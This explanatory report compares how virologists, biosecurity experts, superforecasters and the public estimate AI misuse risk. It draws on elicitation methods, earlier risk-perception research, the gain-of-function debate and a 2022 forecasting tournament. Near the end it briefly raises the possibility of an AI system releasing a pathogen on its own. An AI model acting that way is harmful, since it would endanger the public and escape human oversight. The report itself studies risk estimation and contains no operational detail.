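# How domain expertise shifts judgments of AI misuse risk

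## Who counts as an insider, and what are they asked to judge?

AI misuse risk is the likelihood and scale of harm that people deliberately cause with the help of an AI system. Much of the research on it concerns biological attacks and cyberattacks. Little data exists on deliberate harm traceable to AI, so developers and governments rely on the judgment of people who seem likely to know. Those judgments differ partly by profession. Someone who works in a field that AI might help attackers exploit often sees the danger differently from a generalist forecaster, an AI researcher or a member of the public.

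A forecasting exercise attached to a laboratory trial shows how wide the gap can be. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete three core laboratory tasks within eight weeks. Some novices would have only the internet; others would also have large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots). The median virologist expected 30% to succeed with the internet alone and 40% with LLMs. The median superforecaster expected 8% and 16%, and the biosecurity experts fell in between. (The trial's own figures came out at 6.6% and 5.2%.)

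Uplift is the improvement in a person's success at a task when given an AI system, compared with other resources such as the internet. The virologists' forecasts imply an uplift of 10 percentage points and the superforecasters' imply 8, so the two groups hardly differ. Most of the gap between their forecasts of novices' success with AI comes from their different estimates of how well novices would do without it. These uplift figures are differences between medians, which is a crude measure, and Parry and colleagues call the group differences noisy, though the order of the three groups held in more than 75% of their resamplings of the data. Reporting only that virologists expected more success from novices with AI would be accurate but misleading, because the difference between groups depends as much on the question asked as on who answers it.

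### The groups

Domain experts count as insiders because they have professional knowledge of the field in which the harm would occur. Some are practitioners, such as laboratory virologists, who do the hands-on work that an attacker would have to copy. Others are threat specialists, who study attacks and defences in the field, as most biosecurity researchers do. AI experts build or study AI systems and may know nothing about viruses or network security. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions. The public is everyone else, and researchers mostly learn their views through opinion surveys.

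Real samples do not divide neatly into practitioners and threat specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The institute drew the experts from the faculty of leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Of the 46, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory biology only. The last group, the practitioners who were not also threat specialists, had about eight people, too few to say much about practitioners in general.

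*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, uses the word "expert" even more broadly. Its six subject-matter experts all have a claim to the title, but on different grounds. They included a scholar of emergency management, a statistician, a biochemist with a homeland security consultancy, and a molecular biologist who builds AI systems for science.

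Judging the risk of AI misuse requires knowledge of two fields, AI and the field in which the harm would occur. A virologist may know where a beginner's experiment goes wrong but have little idea whether next year's model could talk the beginner through it. An AI engineer may have the opposite problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists, who regarded domain experts as scarce and those who also knew enough about AI development as "even more rare", yet thought that meaningful estimates needed people with both kinds of knowledge. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, faced the same shortage when they built models of cyberattack risk. A single model could take people with both kinds of knowledge up to a month of part-time work to complete, and the team also experimented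 with using LLMs to play the part of cybersecurity experts.

In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues draw on research in several fields to argue that age, experience, publications and peer recommendation are very poor guides to the quality of a person's estimates. The best guide is past performance on closely related questions, but organisers rarely have a record of it. Superforecasters do have a record, but mostly on topics such as elections and wars. The workshop participants left open whether those topics are closely related to, say, how useful an LLM is at one step of a cyberattack.

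### Four kinds of question

Surveys ask these groups about four different things, and it is easy to run the answers together.

One question put to experts is how likely a harm is now, or on present trends. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. Parry and colleagues asked a similar question, but "human-caused" in theirs covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases, so the answer is not purely an estimate of misuse risk.

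Another question is how likely the harm becomes if AI gains some capability. The answer is a conditional forecast, a probability that assumes some other event has happened. The same experts' median forecast rose to 1.5% on the assumption that an AI system matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting experiments. Because the forecast doesn't cover whether the condition will come true, someone can accept the 1.5% and still believe that no AI system will match that team for decades.

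When AI will gain the capability is therefore a separate question that depends more on knowledge of AI than of viruses. Most participants did not expect the virology result until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists within months of the survey. A respondent who stood by their conditional answer then had reason to raise their estimate of present risk from 0.3% towards 1.5%, without learning anything new about biology or terrorists.

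These are all questions of fact, even if they are hard to answer. How much risk is acceptable is at least partly a question of values. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate how often a part will fail, but engineering alone can't set that limit, because it depends on how people weigh deaths against the cost of preventing them and the benefits of flying. Hemming and colleagues accordingly limit formal elicitation to "scientific questions (not value judgments)". A virologist's training helps her judge what a novice could do, but it gives her no special authority over how many expected deaths a useful product is worth. The same is true of the people who build the product.

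Both sorts of question arise in applying a hazard threshold, the level of AI capability or risk at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards or to withholding a model. Developers have tended to define these thresholds with phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which Jackson and colleagues criticise as too vague to enforce consistently. The report on the laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), also notes that there is no consensus on what meaningful uplift for a novice would be. An expert asked whether a model gives meaningful uplift has to judge both how much it helps and whether that much help matters, so two experts with identical forecasts could give opposite answers.

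### A chain of factors

The factual questions also break into parts, and few people are expert in all of them. In its simplest form the estimate is a multiplication:

expected harm per year = capable people × share who would try × chance of success × size of harm

The numbers below are invented and describe no particular attack.

| Link | Invented value | Running result | Who has professional knowledge of it |
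|---|---|---|---|
| People able to attempt the attack | 100,000 | 100,000 people | Practitioners, especially those who train beginners |
| Share who would try in a given year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 attempts a year | Terrorism researchers, intelligence analysts |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 0.01 successes a year | Practitioners for the technical part, police and security services for the chance of stopping it |
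| Deaths from a success | 10,000 | 100 expected deaths a year | Epidemiologists, emergency planners |

Suppose a virologist and a terrorism researcher agree on every line except the share who would try, which the virologist puts at 1 in 10,000. Her total comes to 10,000 expected deaths a year, a hundred times his. The whole difference comes from her estimate of that share, on which her bench experience has no bearing. But a survey would show that the virologist is far more worried than the threat specialist, and a reader might infer that bench experience reveals a danger that outsiders can't see. Her figure also implies ten attempts and one success every year, which doesn't fit the history of the last few decades. A superforecaster with no biology background who habitually checks estimates against past frequencies might well notice that first.

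AI affects particular links in the chain. If a model makes ten times as many people capable, the table's 100 expected deaths become 1,000. If the share of people who try also doubles because the task is easier, the figure becomes 2,000. Righetti stresses this interaction because an assessment that changes one link and holds the others constant may badly underestimate the total. A practitioner is well placed to judge the tenfold change but not the doubling. For the same reason, Jackson and colleagues describe model capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves. A higher score on a biology test bears directly on what people are able to do, but the risk also depends on attackers' motives and society's defences.

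Working models are more elaborate. Righetti uses six parameters and estimates several of them separately for people with different levels of training. Murray and colleagues distinguish the number of attackers from the number of attempts each makes in a year, because AI might draw in new attackers and let existing ones work faster. Dividing the question more finely makes each part easier to estimate, but experts may picture different attack routes as they estimate the parts, and multiplying the estimates then gives a figure that doesn't describe any coherent event. A broad question lets an expert draw on a general sense of how often such attacks succeed.

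Some links may have no insiders. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, a paper on elicitation for public policy, distinguishes topics on which somebody has knowledge that can support a prediction from topics on which nobody does. The share of capable people who would attempt mass murder with a pathogen seems close to the second kind, because there are so few cases to learn from. In Righetti's survey, uncertainty widened as the questions moved away from the laboratory. The typical range spanned about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic, and three for expected deaths.

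### How elicitation works

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgments from experts and combining them. Hemming and colleagues describe a version called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Murray and colleagues adopted for AI risk. Each participant first works alone, writing down the lowest plausible value for a quantity, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two bounds. The bounds come first so that people consider the extremes before settling on a number. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers under codenames and asks about the differences, for example what would have to happen for the high figure to be right. The group uses the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and nobody has to agree. Each person then answers again in private, and an analyst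 combines the second set of answers.

Questions about AI misuse are often conditional. Murray and colleagues give experts a test task and ask them to suppose that it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve (more than nine times in ten). The experts then estimate how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to the model could complete a given step of an attack. Repeating the question for about five tasks of rising difficulty gives a rough curve of risk against capability. The team also gives domain experts some practice in probabilistic reasoning and brings superforecasters into the discussion to probe the experts' reasons.

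The guide by Hemming and colleagues gives an example in which the second round reduced a large error. Experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining expert's answer raised the group's mean to 10.16. After discussion, three people revised their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14.

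That sensitivity to a single extreme answer is a good reason for surveys on AI misuse to report the median, the answer with half the group above it and half below. They also need to report a range, because the median doesn't show how much the answers vary. When Parry and colleagues asked for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, the median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold spread. It is also hard to check who was right. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A well-calibrated person who claims 70% confidence on ten similar questions should be right on about seven. Measuring calibration takes many questions with known answers, and there are almost none about catastrophes.

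In a Delphi study, participants answer in rounds, seeing the group's anonymous answers and revising their own if they wish. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to military forecasting at RAND, the US research organisation, and describes its purpose as helping a group towards consensus. IDEA is a modified Delphi without that aim. Convergence is in any case hard to interpret. When Parry and colleagues went back to their 77 respondents after three months, 65 answered again, now knowing both the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Their estimates of outbreak risk drew noticeably closer together, but the design cannot separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of seeing the other forecasts.

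Righetti let respondents revise too, after showing them a summary of the group's answers and reasons. They had read a draft of his estimates before they began, which informed them but may also have pulled them towards his numbers. Even so, some respondents' ranges did not overlap. The uncertainty within both the expert and superforecaster groups was much larger than the difference between them.

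## What did earlier research find about experts judging risks in their own field?

By the 1970s psychologists were comparing how experts and the public viewed the risks of disputed technologies such as nuclear power and pesticides. The best-known result is that experts thought nuclear power much safer than the public did. But that result depends partly on what each group meant by risk, and later surveys found that experts' views also differed by discipline and employer.

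### Rating thirty hazards

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported the classic comparison of expert and lay judgments of risk. They asked a group of experts and three lay groups (members of the League of Women Voters, students, and members of a community service club) to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, including handguns, swimming, X-rays and nuclear power. Each participant gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky.

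The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item on the list. The service club ranked it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky than any of the lay groups did. But the experts rated electric power, surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than lay people did.

The groups seem to have been measuring different things. The experts' average scores closely followed the number of people each activity kills in a year, with a correlation of 0.92 (a perfect match would be 1). For the lay groups, the correlation was 0.50 to 0.62. Lay scores also reflected how much people dreaded a hazard and how likely a mishap was to be fatal, but the experts' scores were unrelated to any of the nine such characteristics the researchers asked about.

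The possibility of disaster mattered most for nuclear power. The researchers asked people to estimate the deaths in an ordinary year and how many times worse a disastrous year would be. Multiplying the two answers gave more than 10,000 nuclear deaths in a disastrous year for almost 40% of respondents, and at least 100,000 for more than a quarter. The Reactor Safety Study, a large US government assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and that the odds against it happening in the following year were about 2 million to 1.

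The public may not simply have had the facts wrong, because the official figure was shaky too. A later review committee was "certain that the error bands are understated". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives this as one example of how experts may be as overconfident as anyone else when they have to go beyond their data. In another example, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it, although three or four should have.

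In another test, the researchers showed experienced car mechanics a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with several major causes left out, and asked what share of failures belonged under "all other problems". The mechanics were almost as bad as lay people at allowing for the missing causes. A biologist working from a list of ways an AI model might help an attacker could make the same mistake.

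The experts in *Rating the Risks* did well at a task that resembled recalling statistics. Good statistics exist for handguns and commercial aviation, but there were few for reactor accidents at the time, and there are few for AI misuse now.

### Toxicologists

Chemicals are a better test of how people judge risks in their own field, because toxicologists study little else. In 1992, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic published a survey of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. *Intuitive Toxicology*, by Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, gives a shorter account of the same work (Nancy Kraus had by then become Nancy Neil).

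Toxicologists and the public differed most over dose. Toxicologists hold that any substance can do harm if the dose is large enough, so they think first about the amount. Lay respondents tended to sort chemicals into safe ones and dangerous ones. Fewer than half of the Portland sample, and fewer than a quarter of a later national sample, recognised that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer. About 40% of the public said they did everything they could to avoid chemicals in daily life. Much of the public's extra worry came from not knowing what the experts knew about dose.

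The toxicologists disagreed with one another on other points. Many doubted that animal tests, the main method of their science, predict harm to people. Those in industry also saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, gives the US percentages alongside those from their 1995 replication in Canada. The table shows how many toxicologists agreed that if a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will cause cancer in humans.

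| Survey | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |

Scepticism about animal testing doesn't explain this. In the US survey, industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than other toxicologists that animal tests are valid in general. They were less confident than the others only when asked about a test that had found cancer, the result that would cost an employer money.

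Differences in work experience, as well as self-interest, could explain the gap. Industry toxicologists in Canada had more experience of product testing and of working with human subjects, while academics did more research and less risk assessment. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, so a gap of 14 to 16 percentage points could be partly chance, but it is more credible because it repeats the US pattern. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the effect of employer is reliable but that its cause is unknown.

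The Canadian study compared 150 toxicologists with 1,506 members of the public. For 36 of the 38 hazards, members of the public were more likely than toxicologists to call the hazard a "high risk." The two groups also differed on animal evidence. About two thirds of toxicologists agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, but only 51.3% agreed that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans. Among the public, agreement rose from 60.3% on the general statement to 82.3% on the one about cancer.

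The same survey included a technical exercise that is better evidence about expertise than the attitude questions. The toxicologists read a summary of four real animal studies of an unnamed chemical and graded how strong the evidence was in each study that the chemical caused cancer. A panel of the US National Toxicology Program had already graded the same studies. Only eight people, or 5.7%, matched the panel's majority on all four. Those who saw stronger evidence of cancer were also more likely to be women and to rate nuclear power as a high risk to society. Views on nuclear power have no bearing on whether the chemical caused cancer in the animals, so some of what looked like technical judgment must have come from a general outlook on risk. The correlations were modest, but the task was within the experts' own profession.

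Bearth, Roth and colleagues (2024) returned to the subject in *Intuitive toxicology in the 21st century*, with online surveys of the Swiss public and of European professionals who assess risks to human health. They asked about animal tests and about newer alternatives that use cell cultures or computer models. The professionals associated more uncertainty with the alternatives, which was one obstacle to using them. Experts may be wary of a method for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous the chemicals are.

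### Discipline and employer

Surveys that treat scientists as a single group hide differences between fields. Barke and Jenkins-Smith, in *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993), surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about environmental risks, especially nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did.

It isn't obvious which of these people were judging their own field. Physicists and engineers know more about the reactor and the waste container, while life scientists know more about what radiation does to the body. Insiders were therefore less worried than other scientists if the relevant field is the technology, but more worried if it is the harm. AI misuse has the same ambiguity, with AI engineers in the physicists' position and virologists in the life scientists'.

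But the life scientists' views on nuclear waste may have come from broader attitudes rather than from knowledge of radiation. They also saw more environmental risk overall, objected more strongly to imposing risks on people who have not consented, and wanted stricter environmental management. Employer mattered too, regardless of discipline. Scientists at universities and in state or local government saw more nuclear risk than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories. This resembles the toxicologists' pattern, but the divide is not simply between public and private employers, because federal employees saw less risk, as those in the private sector did.

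### How general is the gap?

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had directly compared how experts and the public judge risk. They found little evidence that the two groups judge risk differently, or that experts' judgments are more accurate. The early studies had weak methods, and the later ones did not separate expertise from social and demographic differences that also affect how people see risk.

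The Canadian toxicology survey illustrates Rowe and Wright's criticism. Men made up 76.7% of the toxicologists who replied, and women tend to rate hazards as riskier than men do, both among toxicologists and in the general public. Comparing a mostly male profession with the whole population will therefore exaggerate the effect of training. This is unlikely to account for the entire difference on 36 hazards, and it can't explain the misunderstanding about dose. Rowe and Wright's criticism is more damaging to the claim that experts are more accurate, because very few researchers had tested that claim.

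Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, found only one earlier test of accuracy, which used 15 experts from mixed backgrounds. They ran a new one with insurance underwriters and university students. They asked how often various events kill people rather than asking for a rating of "risk", which people can interpret as they like. The underwriters did better on several measures, but not by much. Both groups were quite good at ranking the events, but they overestimated the chance of dying from them and underestimated how much more common some causes of death are than others. In surveys on AI, a group can likewise be right about which of two dangers is greater while its probabilities for both are badly off.

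Experts are sometimes more worried than the public. Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, asked 363 leading US nanotechnology researchers and 1,015 US adults identically worded questions about the technology. The scientists were more optimistic about its benefits and less worried about five of the seven risks, but more worried about the other two, pollution and new health problems. Scheufele and colleagues point out that specialists and regulators had been discussing those two hazards while the mass media paid little attention, so most of the public had no occasion to think about them.

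One of the five risks that worried the public more than the scientists was terrorists using nanotechnology. This is the closest these surveys come to a question about misuse, but it lay outside the scientists' professional knowledge.

### The gain-of-function dispute

The closest precedent for current arguments about AI and biology is the dispute over gain-of-function research, in which scientists estimated the danger of work in their own laboratories. This research alters a pathogen so that it acquires a new property, such as spreading more easily. In October 2014, after experiments that made bird flu transmissible between ferrets had caused alarm, the US government paused new funding for it. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the pause ended in December 2017, after officials had drawn up an oversight framework. The argument was mainly about accidents rather than attacks,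 but the people involved were all estimating the chance of a pandemic from very sparse data, and their estimates differed by a factor of tens of millions.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause. Lipsitch is an epidemiologist, and Inglesby worked at a centre for health security. They multiplied two numbers:

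chance of a pandemic = chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus × chance that the infection then spreads worldwide

US records showed four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years at high-security laboratories, or 0.2% a year. One estimate multiplied this rate by a 5% to 60% chance of worldwide spread, taken from simple models, to get a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work.

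They then estimated that such a pandemic would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people, for an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The 2 million looks like a mistake, because their own lowest inputs (24% of 7 billion people infected, 1% of whom die) give about 17 million, and the expected toll of 2,000 only fits a figure near that. Rozell repeated the 2 million in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research*, and *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethics paper for the US National Institutes of Health, quoted it from him.

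Ron Fouchier, the virologist who had led one of the ferret experiments, criticized the calculation at a symposium in December 2014, saying he preferred "no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers". In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) adjusted the same US records for conditions in his laboratory at Erasmus MC in the Netherlands. He concluded that an infection would occur there less than once in a million years, and one that spread to anybody else less than once in 33 billion years.

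His estimate is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The table breaks that factor down.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by about | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only viral infections (none on record, so "less than one"), and ten staff instead of the average 34 per laboratory | 14 | US records |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training, working in pairs | 10 | His assumption |
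| Vaccinated staff | 3 | Vaccine trials in the general population |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Clinical studies |
| An infected worker sheds less virus | 100 | His assumption, citing studies of vaccines and antivirals |
| Quarantine cuts contacts from about 100 to one or none | 100 | Laboratory policy |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | His assumption |

Most of this reduction depends on the assumption that any exposure would happen inside the laboratory and that staff would notice it in time. Otherwise, nobody takes the antivirals or goes into quarantine, and an untreated worker sheds more virus. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, cite a simulation that put the chance of an escape going undetected at 5% to 15%. If the true figure is 5%, quarantine can't help with one infection in twenty, so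 even if it works perfectly in the other nineteen, it can't divide the overall risk by much more than 20, yet Fouchier divides by 100. He also multiplies the safeguards together as if each would fail independently, when a single unnoticed exposure would disable several at once.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) raised several such objections in their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*. In three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), they noted, staff had sent out dangerous material they believed to be harmless, and precautions in the laboratory of origin can't protect people who receive a sample elsewhere. They argued that Fouchier had counted the protection from vaccines and drugs twice, because the recorded infection rate of 0.2% already included many workers who had them available. They also called his factor of 10 arbitrary,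 and thought that vaccination and antivirals would reduce the virus an infected worker sheds by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100.

They also objected to how he used the lack of viral infections in the US records. If an event has not occurred in some number of laboratory-years, a standard rule of thumb is that its true rate could still be as high as 3 divided by that number. Here that limit is about 0.15% a year, only slightly lower than the 0.2% they had started with.

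If Fouchier was right that a virus adapted to ferrets may be harmless to people, the experiments were safer but also less useful for identifying which natural viruses threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby considered a hypothetical case in which only a quarter of the ferret strains would be dangerous to humans. The risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, a level they still considered exceptionally high, and health officials who relied on the results would focus on the wrong virus three times out of four.

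Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, asked what would follow if Fouchier were right about infections. For any number of laboratories and years, the chance of at least one infection escaping is

1 − (1 − p)^(laboratories × years)

where p is the chance for one laboratory in one year. Klotz assumed 30 laboratories working for ten years. With p at the recorded 0.2%, the formula gives 45%. With his own guess for a very careful laboratory, one tenth of that, it gives 6%. With Fouchier's one in a million it gives 0.03%. Klotz then assumed a 10% chance that an escape causes a pandemic and 140 million deaths if it does, and so even Fouchier's infection rate led to 4,200 expected deaths.

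That calculation uses Fouchier's figure for infections but ignores his figure for spread, so it doesn't quite follow his assumptions. With both figures, the expected toll over the ten years falls from 4,200 to about one. Adding up the risk across laboratories was a useful correction, since policy covers all of them and few will be as careful as the best. But the argument still depends on whether the safeguards would work when someone makes a mistake.

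Risk estimates had already swung in a similar way for a planned US laboratory for animal diseases. Klotz and Sylvester recount that the government first put the chance of an escape at about 70% over 50 years, then revised it to 0.11%. A committee of the National Research Council rejected the revised figure, partly because it relied on optimistic assumptions about human error. Klotz and Sylvester, who are critics of the research, also chose their assumptions, using the older figure for their worst case of a 27% chance of a pandemic from ten laboratories in ten years.

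Fouchier and his critics disagreed about which data were relevant, so more data might not have brought them together. Rozell reports that Fouchier dismissed the CDC accidents because they had caused no infections, had not involved an engineered flu virus, or had happened in a different kind of laboratory. His critics took them as evidence that safety procedures fail in general. Fouchier knew his own laboratory far better than they did, but he was also defending his own research, as he openly declared. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people without a personal stake to run the official assessment, though they had taken a public position on the question themselves.

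The US government commissioned an outside assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the assessment suggested a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in US research of this type would cause a global pandemic. Even the low end is far above what Fouchier calculated. Gryphon also judged the risk from deliberate misuse to be about as serious as the risk from accidents. Fouchier's letter had covered misuse in little more than a sentence about the absence of recorded releases.

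## Do biology and biosecurity experts expect more harm than generalist forecasters?

The gain-of-function dispute was among a handful of scientists, several of whom had a public position to defend. Since 2022, several studies have asked both domain experts and superforecasters about biological disasters, and three of them compare the two groups' risk estimates. In one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the experts expected far more harm from the worst outcomes than the superforecasters did. In the other two, the groups gave similar answers.

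### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. Participants made forecasts alone, then joined teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Williams reports the biological results in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

The organisers kept the worst biological outcomes out of these debates because a written discussion of how a pathogen might kill billions could help an attacker. Participants instead forecast those outcomes in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table shows group medians for the chance of each outcome by 2100. The figures for "more than 1%" come from the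 last stage of the tournament, and the rest come from the final survey.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% | 3.63% | 8.14% | 2.2 |
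| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% | 1% | 0.85% | 0.85 |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |

These are not estimates of misuse risk, because the questions separated pathogens by whether they were engineered, not by whether they were released deliberately. An engineered virus can escape from a laboratory by accident, and an attacker can release a natural one.

Most of the hundredfold gap on engineered pathogens comes from the step between catastrophe (10% of people killed) and extinction. Going by the medians, superforecasters thought that about one in five engineered pandemics that kill 1% of people would go on to kill 10%, and the experts thought a little under one in three would. The superforecasters gave a catastrophe about a 1 in 80 chance of ending in extinction, while the experts gave it 1 in 3. These ratios are rough because the medians used to calculate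 them may come from different people. But they suggest that the groups disagreed less about whether a terrible engineered pandemic would happen than about whether anyone would survive it. Survival depends on isolated communities and government responses as well as on virology.

The gap was also much smaller when the tournament began. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median for extinction by an engineered pathogen fell about tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly. Williams found the same changes among people who completed both surveys, so dropouts don't explain them. Persuasion also seems to have had little effect, since Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that across the whole tournament neither side persuaded the other much in four months of discussion. Both groups also cut their estimates of extinction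 from natural pathogens about tenfold, so some of the change may have come from practice at writing very small probabilities.

The experts' medians come from very few people. Fourteen biorisk experts took the first survey and seven took the final one, compared with 73 superforecasters. With seven answers, the median is the fourth-highest, so it is a single person's answer. The original fourteen included eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two medical doctors and one professor. Six worked on health security, and only a few worked in fields such as synthetic biology that might have given them laboratory experience. Because they were mostly threat specialists, the results are weak evidence of what practitioners think.

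They were also unusual among threat specialists. The organisers advertised widely and contacted university departments and laboratories, but also approached organisations that work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and posted on a forum for effective altruists, many of whom worry about such threats. When a reader asked about this, the organisers said they would expect their biorisk experts to be more concerned about catastrophe than attendees at the Global Health Security Conference.

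### What the forecasters had to go on

Forecasters could start from history when estimating the risk of natural pandemics. Teams most often put the past rate of pandemics that kill more than 1% of people at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, and several noted that such rates would imply a roughly 20% to 24% chance of one by 2100. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *the extinction tournament* uses this long record to check whether the forecasters were sensible.

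Most forecasters then adjusted the historical rate downwards, usually because medicine has improved. The superforecasters' estimates were about a sixth of the historical rate and the experts' about two fifths. The two groups still differed twofold despite starting from the same rate, though they nearly agreed on natural pandemics that kill 10% of people.

There is no comparable record for deliberate attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era at effectively zero. The tournament's teams disagreed about whether to count attempted or suspected attacks. Most counted only attacks that would have met the question's definition, which gave a rate of zero for most of the bioweapons questions. In cybersecurity, by contrast, researchers can use breach reports and tests on real systems to correct wrong estimates.

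The teams' arguments then depended on how hard it is to engineer a virus that is deadly and contagious enough, and whether anyone who had one would use it. Many forecasters doubted that a state would want a weapon it couldn't aim. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want one as a deterrent, and that a group trying to kill everyone wouldn't need to aim it. Each team combined its members' reasons in a shared document, so it isn't clear how much experts and superforecasters disagreed with each other.

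### Fewer large attacks, more extinction

The tournament also asked how many times certain kinds of events would happen by 2050. The experts were not consistently more worried on these questions. The bioweapon rows below add the medians for attacks by state and non-state actors.

| Expected number of events by 2050 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory escape kills more than 1,000 people | 0.68 | 0.5 |
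| Bioweapon kills more than 1,000 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Bioweapon kills more than 100,000 | 0.19 | 0 |

The experts also expected fewer international health emergencies. They thought more countries would be suspected of having a bioweapons programme than the superforecasters did (10.5 versus 7), but they were much less suspicious of the United States.

The zero in the last row is hard to reconcile with the experts' other forecasts. They gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, yet the median expert expected no bioweapon to kill even 100,000. The difference in dates may explain part of the discrepancy, since one forecast runs to 2100 and the other to 2050. Accidents with engineered pathogens could also explain some of it. The questions about attacks were optional, so a different subset of the experts may have answered them. A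 median of zero also allows for a few high answers.

Williams suggests two other possibilities. The experts may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes to disaster. Or they may have had in mind a route that the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own. If they were thinking of an AI acting on its own, some of their extra concern is not about misuse, which requires a person who intends the harm.

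### An epidemic in 2028

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study asked about a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. This is a smaller and nearer event than the tournament's catastrophe, which required about 800 million deaths.

The 46 experts were also closer to the practice of biology than the tournament's 14 experts. Of the 46, 78% had a doctorate and 76% had at least some expertise in laboratory biology. But the institute also recruited at think tanks and at workshops on AI and biosecurity, so the sample probably had a higher share of worried people than biology as a whole.

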